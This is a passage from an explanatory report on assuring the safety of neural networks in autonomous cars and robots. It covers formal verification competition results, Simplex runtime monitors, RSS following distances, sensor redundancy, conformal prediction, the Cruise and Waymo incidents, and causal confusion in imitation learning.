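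The overall share of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the checks concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and the winner solved all of those and 91% of the rest. But three of the image sets exclude problems that a simpler method could already solve, so the overall share can't serve as an upper or lower estimate for a typical network.

The traffic sign results are the most worrying for cars. Two of the three classifiers were more than 95% accurate on German road signs, yet the winner found a damaging change in 36 of the 45 checks and proved none safe. The checks used only nine images, each with five sizes of change. The networks were also simplified for devices with little computing power, so the result is weak evidence about the classifiers in commercial cars. It does show that a classifier can be accurate on held-out images and still be vulnerable to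 small changes.

### Whether to trust a verifier

A verifier can itself contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the tool in last place had 955, partly because of a late programming error.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition's organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. ACT had made ten errors on other problem sets. Ladner and colleagues warn that the vision transformer problems are poorly suited to exposing false proofs, because the designers had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples.

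Another gap arises because many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, while the computer in a car rounds every result. Katz and colleagues kept rounding errors small in Reluplex but acknowledged that they could not guarantee its answers. The usual solution in other fields is for the solver to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it, and the competition's organisers want to require this eventually. Such checks would be especially useful for a tool such as Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months, mostly with an AI model writing the code. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the main track, but a safety assessor would want stronger evidence that its answers can be trusted.

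### A network in a loop with a vehicle

The ACAS Xu proofs cover individual instructions from the network. They don't show that an aircraft following those instructions will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft moves and on the network's later instructions. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

Closed-loop verification adds a mathematical model of the vehicle. If s is the vehicle's state (its position and speed, for example), f the network and g the model of its motion, then:

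next state = g(s, f(s))

One method is to calculate every state the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. As with the interval bounds, each step adds some overestimation, and over many steps the calculated set can become too large to be useful.

Another method needs to check only one time step. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever a motorised walker's speed is between 0 and 1 metre per second, its speed one step later will be between 0.1 and 0.9. The new speed is within the original range, so the same proof applies to every later step. The walker will therefore never exceed 1 metre per second, provided the model of its motion is right. The 2026 competition included 12 checks of this type for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and disproving six.

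A related set of problems used a network trained to control a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. A function V, trained along with the network, measures how far the aircraft is from its target state. If V decreases at every step from every state in a region, an aircraft that starts there will settle at the target. Each check covered the states between two values of V, and the time limit averaged just under half a minute. The two leading tools solved all 80 checks, proving 68 and disproving 12. No other tool solved more than nine.

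The quadrotor problem is much simpler than driving. The network has 275 weights and six inputs, and the aircraft moves in only two dimensions. The designers replaced the aircraft's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, to make the proofs easier. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the imitation. To extend them to a real aircraft, someone would have to bound how far its motion differs from the imitation's, including the effects of wind and worn propellers.

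A set of 50 problems based on adaptive cruise control shows how narrowly some properties hold or fail. The winner claimed 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while the next two tools each claimed 32 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each of those two tools must therefore have claimed a counterexample to at least one property that the winner proved. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because these counterexamples broke the property by less than the tolerance for rounding errors. A developer could avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter property than the car needs.

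Engineers have also applied these methods to a complete robot, though only in part. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables using sonar. Its developers verified some aspects of the closed loop and properties of the networks that interpret the sonar images, and used simulation to check their models. The same report describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which tests on physical hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. A proof based on the same model as the simulation could also have missed these problems.

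### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

For a pedestrian detector, the property that matters most is easy to state in words:

for every image with a pedestrian in the car's path, the detector reports a pedestrian

A verifier can't check a requirement about pedestrians in the car's path until someone defines, in terms of millions of pixel values, which images show one. The definition would have to include people in foil blankets, people pushing bicycles, and people half hidden behind vans. It would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train one.

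Researchers therefore prove a substitute property called local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled, allow every pixel value to change by a small amount, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost identical to the original.

Proving local robustness doesn't remove the need for statistics. Developers trained one network in the 2026 competition specifically to be easy to verify. It labelled 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would keep their correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. The 66.0% is an average over 10,000 test photographs, so it predicts how often the property will hold in use only if the new photographs resemble those. Held-out accuracy relies on the same assumption.

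The provable network was also less accurate than ordinary networks, which label more than 95% of the same photographs correctly. A network trained to resist changes of up to 8 levels labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered only 35.5% of the photographs. A car with a provable but much less accurate detector would probably be more dangerous.

Small changes to pixels are also not the main danger on the road. A foil blanket changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. Robustness to a change of two brightness levels would not have prevented the San Antonio crash, where the Waymo car detected the water and drove into it anyway, or the Tempe crash, where the Uber car failed partly because its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

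One set of competition problems uses a more realistic change, a slight movement of the camera inside a room. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Robustness proofs can rule out errors from low levels of sensor noise, and a counterexample can reveal a fragile network before it goes into a car. But the proofs cover a small part of the risk, and they are still infeasible for large networks. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 70 times as many weights as VGG-16, and it is a transformer, a type of network that is hard to verify even at a tiny size.

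### Properties over physical quantities

Defenders of verification can reply that a car's developers don't have to start with pixels. If the software has separate stages, the planning stage receives positions, speeds and distances, much as the ACAS Xu networks do. Developers could then require, for example:

if the estimated water depth is more than 20 centimetres, the planned speed is zero

A failure to meet this requirement is the kind of fault that Waymo described in San Antonio. A verifier could have found such a fault before release if the planner received a depth estimate and someone had thought to write the rule. After every software update, the verifier could also recheck the rule in minutes or hours, while a fleet might need months of driving and several storms to collect comparable evidence.

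This is the most promising use of verification in cars, but it has two weaknesses. First, the proof assumes the earlier stages are right. A planner proven to stop for deep water will still drive into it if the perception software estimates the depth at 5 centimetres. Second, an end-to-end network has no separate depth estimate, so developers can't state the rule in this form.

The other weakness is that people write the specification and can get it wrong. Uber had programmed its car to wait one second before emergency braking, and a verifier checking that rule would have confirmed that the car followed it. A specification can also include unnecessary rules, such as the one that 35 ACAS Xu networks broke. A proof can show that the software meets the specification, but engineers still have to validate the specification itself through hazard analysis, testing and experience. They may well leave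 out the same rare cases that were missing from the training images, such as the unicyclist.

### Generating the images

A second reply is to describe a scene by a few physical quantities and let another network draw it. Researchers train a generator to turn those quantities into a camera image, then join it to the network they want to verify. The verifier treats the two as one large network whose inputs are the physical quantities:

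distance to the vehicle ahead → generated image → estimated distance

In one such set of problems in the 2026 competition, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the rest of the scene. The property to prove is that a second network, given the image, estimates a distance close to the input distance. The images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide, but the joined networks have up to 68 million weights. The two best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties, disproved 12 and left one unsolved.

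Another set uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Here the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The property is that the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula, which other tools can use in closed-loop proofs. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and the property held in 59 of them.

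This approach allows proofs about a camera-based system in terms an engineer understands. It also reduces thousands of inputs to four or five, which makes splitting the input ranges practical again. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If nobody in the training data wore a foil blanket, the generator will probably never produce an image of someone wearing one, so the proof can hold even if the detector misses real people in foil blankets.

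The generator therefore has the same weakness as a learned simulator. Developers would have to show that for every real scene in the operational design domain, some input makes the generator produce a sufficiently similar image. They can gather evidence for this by testing, but they can't prove it without defining what a real scene is, which they were trying to avoid.

### Proofs about the decision logic

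A car or robot also contains ordinary software that decides what to do with a network's output, and this software is often much easier to verify than the network. Farrell and colleagues note that explicit rules tend to be more transparent and easier to check than learned components, although learned components usually cope better with large, complex problems. In one of their cases, researchers verified the decision-making rules of Care-O-bot, a domestic robot assistant at the University of Hertfordshire. They also provided support for checking new behaviours that users defined.

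The usual technique is model checking, in which a program examines every sequence of states that a model of the software can reach. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher et al., 2025) applies it to the design of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A simple controller supervises the robot. If the radiation exceeds one threshold, the robot slows down, and if it exceeds a higher one, the robot stops and waits for people to retrieve it. In both cases, the robot ignores operator instructions that might override these actions. The controller has only a few modes, so a model checker can examine all their combinations, which would be impossible for a large network.

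The same method might have exposed Waymo's school bus fault. Suppose engineers had written two rules, one to stay stopped while a school bus's lights are flashing and one to avoid blocking priority vehicles. A model checker could look for any sequence of events in which the second rule makes the car break the first. This would work only if both rules were explicit in the software, and Waymo hasn't disclosed whether they were.

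The model checker's conclusions also depend on which failures the engineers include in the model. In Austin, a car drove past a loading school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer about the bus. If the engineers had assumed that remote workers always answer correctly, they could have proved that the car never passes a loading school bus, and it would still have passed the one in Austin. If they had allowed for wrong answers, the model checker would have found the violation, and they would have had to decide whether a remote worker should be able to release the car at all. Engineers can apply similar proofs to a small safeguard that overrides an unverified network, but the proofs still depend on what the safeguard's own sensors detect.

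## Safeguards around a learned component

When engineers can't verify a neural network, they can add a small program that they can check, which monitors the machine and overrides the network before it does something dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the network's authority without having to verify the network. Marcus and Davis suggested restricting what a machine can do, and this is one way to do it.

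### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers safely. A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt, and a runtime monitor selects which of the two is in control.

Suppose a test vehicle is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second (m/s), and its safe controller can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop. But the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the network could accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks:

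distance covered before the next check = 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 metres

stopping distance from the new speed = 10.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.6 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch controllers when the wall is less than about 11.6 metres away.

To prove that the vehicle is safe, engineers define a set of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can always avoid a crash. They prove that the monitor switches before any command from the network could take the vehicle out of that set. They also have to show that the monitor's measurements are accurate enough and that the switch works even if the network's computer freezes. If all of this holds, a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state will never hit the wall, whatever the network does. The proof deals with a brake and a short formula, so engineers don't have to analyze the network's millions of weights.

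Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging an arm beneath it. A network with 769 parameters did the balancing. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor used the angles and speeds of the rod and arm to calculate an index that ran from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and stayed in control until it fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two controllers. After a strong push, the safe controller brought the rod back to balance.

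The experiment did not provide a full proof. A guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, as in the wall example, but Nesti and colleagues used only the current state because they had little computing time to spare. They checked the edge of the recoverable region by simulating many points on it, but acknowledge that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

The safe controller is often the hardest part to design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller always rolls the aircraft and pulls up. A car in traffic has no single manoeuvre that works everywhere. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) therefore proposes a design that doesn't need a proven safe controller. In designs of this type, the software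 checks each new plan before using it, and if the plan fails, the vehicle continues with the last one that passed.

### A provable following distance

For driving, the best-known set of checkable rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its simplest rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the vehicle ahead:

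safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ the response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, B, while the car behind accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

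Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 miles per hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s²:

safe distance = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 metres |
| The vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 metres |
| The car behind can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 metres |
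| The response time is 1 second | 63 metres |
| The vehicle ahead stops instantly | 68 metres |

When the gap becomes too small, the car has the response time to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. This holds because the gap was safe just before it became too small, and a safe gap always leaves enough room for the required braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for vehicles travelling in the same direction and for oncoming vehicles.

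Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can monitor a learned planner. The software calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest limit to whatever the planner proposes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the assumptions, because stricter assumptions make cars safer but slow traffic.

A car that follows the RSS rules can still be in a crash. If vehicles surround it on a motorway, it can't prevent one of them from hitting it. RSS would also do little to stop other drivers from running into the back of a Waymo car.

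Like other proofs about planning software, this one takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the software estimates that the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s but its true speed is 15 m/s, a car that keeps a gap of 43 metres is too close, because the real safe distance is 54 metres. If the software misses the vehicle, the rule sets no limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensors to make such errors rare.

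### Redundancy and common causes

Suppose a car has two separate systems for detecting obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. But a shared cause, such as fog, may sometimes make both fail. If p is each system's failure probability and β is the share of its failures with a common cause:

probability that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

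| Share of failures with a common cause | Both systems fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 time in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 time in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 time in 100,000 |

If just 1% of failures have a common cause, two redundant systems can fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Making both systems ten times more reliable would then reduce joint failures by a factor of only about ten, instead of 100. Adding a third system with the same weakness would hardly help.

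Cameras, radar and lidar are a good combination because they work in different ways. Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, which rarely confuse a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report objects that aren't there.

They propose three independently engineered systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger at most p times per hour and raises a false alarm at most p times per hour, the vote is wrong at a rate of no more than:

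6 × c × p²

The factor c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would if independent. If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000 hours, the limit is 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets their target of one per billion. They conclude that developers need data from roughly 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

That conclusion depends on c, which is very hard to measure. If 1% of failures have a common cause, c is about 1,000, and the limit becomes 600 times the target. Any two of the systems would then fail together about once in 10 million hours, so 100,000 hours of data would have a 99% chance of containing no joint failure of that pair. The developer could easily believe that the systems were independent. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with multiple versions of a program.

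Many things could cause several sensors to fail together. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) review sensor faults in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, including timing mismatches between sensors and misalignment caused by vibration or heat. They provide software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Developers can use it to look for joint failures instead of assuming there are none.

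Neural networks can also be a common cause of failure in redundant systems. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that simple networks processing data from the same sensor tend to make the same errors. The result doesn't directly apply to networks that use different kinds of sensor, but the paper warns against assuming that their errors are independent.

Many driverless car designs merge all the sensor data into a single model of the scene, so one bad sensor can corrupt the whole model. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends two separate systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely without the other.

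### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's driving software relies on cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, so a company can fit them to millions of cars. They also have high resolution and capture details that radar and lidar can't, such as the colour of a traffic light. People drive mainly by sight, which shows that images contain enough information for a human brain to drive.

Extra sensors also create disagreements. If a car brakes whenever either of two systems detects an obstacle, it gets the false alarms of both, but if it brakes only when both detect one, it misses any obstacle that either one misses. A developer with one kind of sensor avoids this problem and can concentrate on improving a single system.

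However, that system has to be much more reliable. In the example with 1% common causes, a camera system could miss only one obstacle in a million if it were to match two systems that each miss one in 10,000. Extra cameras help if mud covers one lens, but low sun or a fault in the shared network can affect several at once. A camera-only car could still be safe enough, and a large enough record of driving on roads without a driver would be good evidence of that. Without such a record, its developer has to support the claim without the evidence that a second type of sensor would provide.

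### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Redundant sensors don't help if every network misinterprets what they detect. A monitor can also check whether an input resembles the training data, and make the car more cautious if it doesn't. The network's own confidence is a poor measure of this resemblance, because it can be high even for an image unlike any in the training data.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies such a check to simulated vehicles that follow one another in a line and read speed limit signs. The monitor calculates the Wasserstein distance between a new image and the training data, a measure of how much one set of values must shift to match the other. It then calculates a p-value, the share of random comparison samples that are at least as far from the training data as the new image.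 If the p-value is 0.01 or lower for the red, green or blue channel, the monitor treats the network's answer as unreliable, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

With that threshold, the monitor would wrongly flag between 1% and 3% of familiar images. This is a serious problem when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 2% of familiar ones:

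| In a million scenes | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 19,998 |

Only about one alarm in 210 is genuine. That might be acceptable if the car slows slightly at each alarm, but not if it stops in the road.

"Unfamiliar" is also difficult to define. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable any image was. The network rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. A monitor that relied on these estimates would have accepted the house numbers as familiar. A check based on overall colour may detect fog across the whole image but miss one pedestrian in a foil blanket.

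### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's output, with a mathematical guarantee about how often that margin contains the true value. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. It works with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The developer collects 999 new examples with known distances, called calibration cases, and ranks the network's errors from smallest to largest. For 99% coverage, the margin is the 990th smallest error. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α:

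rank of the error to use = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the next case comes from the same mix of situations as the 999 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. There is therefore at least a 99% chance that its error is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration error.

If that error is 2.5 metres and the network estimates a gap of 45 metres, the range is 42.5 to 47.5 metres. A cautious planner uses the lower end. In the earlier example, the safe distance was 43 metres, so the car should drop back even though the estimate is above 43.

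The guarantee covers the average over all situations. Suppose the range contains the true distance 99.5% of the time in clear weather but only 50% of the time in fog:

1% of driving in fog: 0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 99%

20% of driving in fog: 0.80 × 99.5% + 0.20 × 50% ≈ 90%

Moving the car to a foggier city makes errors outside the margin about ten times more common, with the same network and the same margin. Even in the first city, errors fall outside the margin half the time in fog. Developers can calculate separate margins for fog and clear weather, much as Herd and colleagues estimate performance separately for each situation, but they need enough calibration cases for both.

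In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated the effect of changing conditions using noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They set the margins for 90% coverage, but coverage fell to about 82% when they changed the mix of test cases. Giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new mix restored it to about 90%, but a developer can do this only after learning how the conditions have changed.

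Conformal prediction, like other statistical tests, requires large amounts of data to show that failures are rare. To guarantee that no more than one distance in a million falls outside the margin, a developer needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. The method is therefore more useful for setting everyday safety margins than for demonstrating a very low rate of fatal errors.

### The Cruise crash

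When a monitor detects a problem, the car needs a safe state to fall back to. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, and it usually means stopping, preferably at the roadside. The term is misleading if the car endangers someone while reaching that state.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which draws on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition and had not detected that she was underneath it.

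*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the first vehicle hit her. When the car began to pull over, the software also no longer took into account that the car had probably just run someone over, even though her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. In Tempe, Uber's software had similarly discarded evidence about a person it had already detected.

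In terms of the Simplex architecture, the safe controller was not safe for the car's actual state. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, and engineers could have proved it safe for a car with nobody underneath. A second sensor system might have detected the pedestrian, but a simpler rule to stay put after any collision with a person would also have worked. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software to keep them stationary in similar cases.

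*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests another safeguard, having the car wait for a remote worker's approval before moving after such a crash. This would have prevented the dragging, but waiting for remote approval as a general rule can cause other problems.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they can cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests for confirmation created a backlog.

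Waymo (2026) told California regulators that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them for unrelated reasons such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the other cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 such retrievals.

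SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others obstructed fire crews at two fires, one of them at the substation where the power cut began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

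A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can develop. Suppose there are 800 cars and remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, staff receive about 13 a minute and can answer them promptly. During a power cut, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving:

average time between answers for each car = 800 cars / 80 answers per minute = 10 minutes

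average wait = 10 minutes − 5 minutes of driving = 5 minutes

Half the cars would be waiting for remote help at any moment. The remote staff are a shared point of failure, because the event that makes one car need help makes hundreds of others need it too. Stalled cars also block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that staff may have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

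Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as having a power cut so that its cars send fewer requests. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will cross more junctions without a human check. Human checks can also be wrong, as with the remote worker's answer about the school bus in Austin.

### Choosing a fallback

Whether a car should stop depends on where it is and what is around it. Stopping immediately is right if someone may be under the car, but dangerous on a level crossing or in rising water. The local news site SFist suggests that Waymo's failure to stop for floods was probably an overcorrection, because earlier versions had stopped in traffic for small puddles. A care robot can't always stop safely either, for example when it is halfway through lifting someone.

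A fallback therefore needs a safety target of its own:

deaths per hour from fallbacks = fallbacks per hour × probability of a death per fallback

Making a monitor more sensitive can make a car more dangerous, because the fallback it triggers carries its own risk. If a car uses its fallback once in 1,000 hours, and one fallback in 10,000 kills someone, fallbacks cause one death in 10 million hours. Human driving results in about 3.4 deaths from all causes over the same number of hours. If an oversensitive monitor triggers the same fallback every ten hours, fallbacks cause 100 deaths in 10 million hours, about 29 times the human rate.

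Developers can reduce this risk by giving the car several responses, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap, pulling over or stopping immediately. The software then has to predict the effects of each response in the current situation, including the effects on people it can no longer detect.

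## Causal models in control and accident analysis

Recorded driving shows what happened after drivers chose their own actions, but it doesn't directly show what would have happened if they had acted differently. A car's software needs this information to choose between braking and pulling over. Engineers can calculate it with a structural causal model, which consists of variables, an equation that produces each variable from its causes, and probabilities for background factors that the equations don't explain.

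### Predicting, intervening and looking back

The computer scientist Judea Pearl used such models to separate three kinds of question. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car, at a distance g that is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 metres. The road is slippery on one trip in five, and drivers slow down when it is:

speed: v = 16 m/s on a dry road, 12 m/s on a slippery road

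braking rate: b = 8 m/s² on a dry road, 3 m/s² on a slippery road

stopping distance: d = 0.5v + v² / 2b

collision: the car hits the pedestrian if d is greater than g

The driver takes 0.5 seconds to react. Cars need 24 metres to stop on dry roads and 30 metres on slippery ones, so they hit the pedestrian in 35% of encounters on dry roads and 50% on slippery roads.

Predictions about traffic assume that no one intervenes to change it. The best prediction for a car observed at 12 m/s is a 50% chance of a collision, compared with 35% for a car at 16 m/s. These figures are correct, and an insurer could use them. But they would mislead a developer deciding how fast a car should drive, because they make driving slowly look dangerous.

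An intervention sets a variable from outside, for example with a speed limit that makes every car travel at 12 m/s. Pearl writes this as do(v = 12). To calculate its effect, one replaces the equation for speed with v = 12 and leaves the others alone. The stopping distance on dry roads falls to 15 metres, and the share of collisions there falls to 12.5%:

0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%

Without the limit, the overall figure is 38%. The 12.5% comes from the equation for stopping distance. It couldn't be calculated from a log of past encounters, even one that recorded the road surface, because no driver in the example travels at 12 m/s on a dry road.

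A counterfactual question is about one particular case. Suppose a car travelling at 16 m/s on a dry road hit a pedestrian at 8 m/s, and investigators want to know whether it would have done so at 12 m/s. They first work out the unknown distance from the speed at impact:

g = 0.5 × 16 + (16² − 8²) / (2 × 8) = 20 metres

They then recalculate with a speed of 12 m/s and find that the car would have stopped in 15 metres, with 5 metres to spare. The speed limit reduces the risk for an average pedestrian, but if the equations are right, it would certainly have saved this pedestrian.

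### Waiting for the brake light

In imitation learning, a network learns from recordings of an expert to output the action the expert took. Engineers call the resulting function a policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians, so the extra information makes the first policy worse.

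The mistake is hard to detect in recorded data. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the camera records 10 frames a second. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on is wrong in the frame where braking starts, because the light is still off, and in the frame where it ends. That is two errors in 600 frames, or 99.7% accuracy, and it would be just as accurate on held-out recordings. On the road, the policy would never start braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

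A policy trained to imitate an expert driver can learn to brake when the car's own brake indicator light is on, an error researchers call causal confusion. The light is an effect of braking, not a cause, because switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake. The difference doesn't matter while the expert is driving, but once the policy takes over, its own actions determine what it sees and so create a distribution shift.

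De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. Like the brake light, the previous action helped predict the expert's next one, because experts often repeat their last action.

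All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they took control, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out recordings but also reduced the game score.

The researchers added the misleading input deliberately, so these tasks don't show how often the problem arises naturally. They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and had about twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely.

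### Finding the right inputs by experiment

Developers can hide a misleading input if they know which one it is. De Haan and colleagues propose a method for cases where developers don't know. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection at each training step, then test different subsets to find the best one. Because 30 inputs have about a billion subsets, they assume that each input adds to or subtracts from the result separately, and estimate these effects from a small number of trials.

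In one version, the network performs the task with different subsets of its inputs, and the researchers compare its total scores. This comparison identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. It also removed the effect of the misleading input in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced that effect in Enduro.

In the other version, an expert says what they would do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This improved performance in MountainCar and Hopper but didn't work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert doesn't always lead to a high score.

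The method needs each input to represent a separate factor, but a single pixel may show a pedestrian in one image and a shadow in the next. For the Atari games, the researchers used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed up the inputs in MountainCar, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A real car also can't safely try policies that may fail to brake, so the trials would have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

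In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that requires the ability to start the system in different states, but no expert or score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a true cause. So far they have applied it only to balancing a pole and moving a simple arm.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where a policy repeats its previous action. Because the researchers already know which input is misleading, they can train the policy entirely from recordings. But hiding one input may not be enough. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, a policy trained without the last velocity command used the drone's measured velocity as a shortcut instead, since it contains much the same information.

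### Cars that stop and never restart

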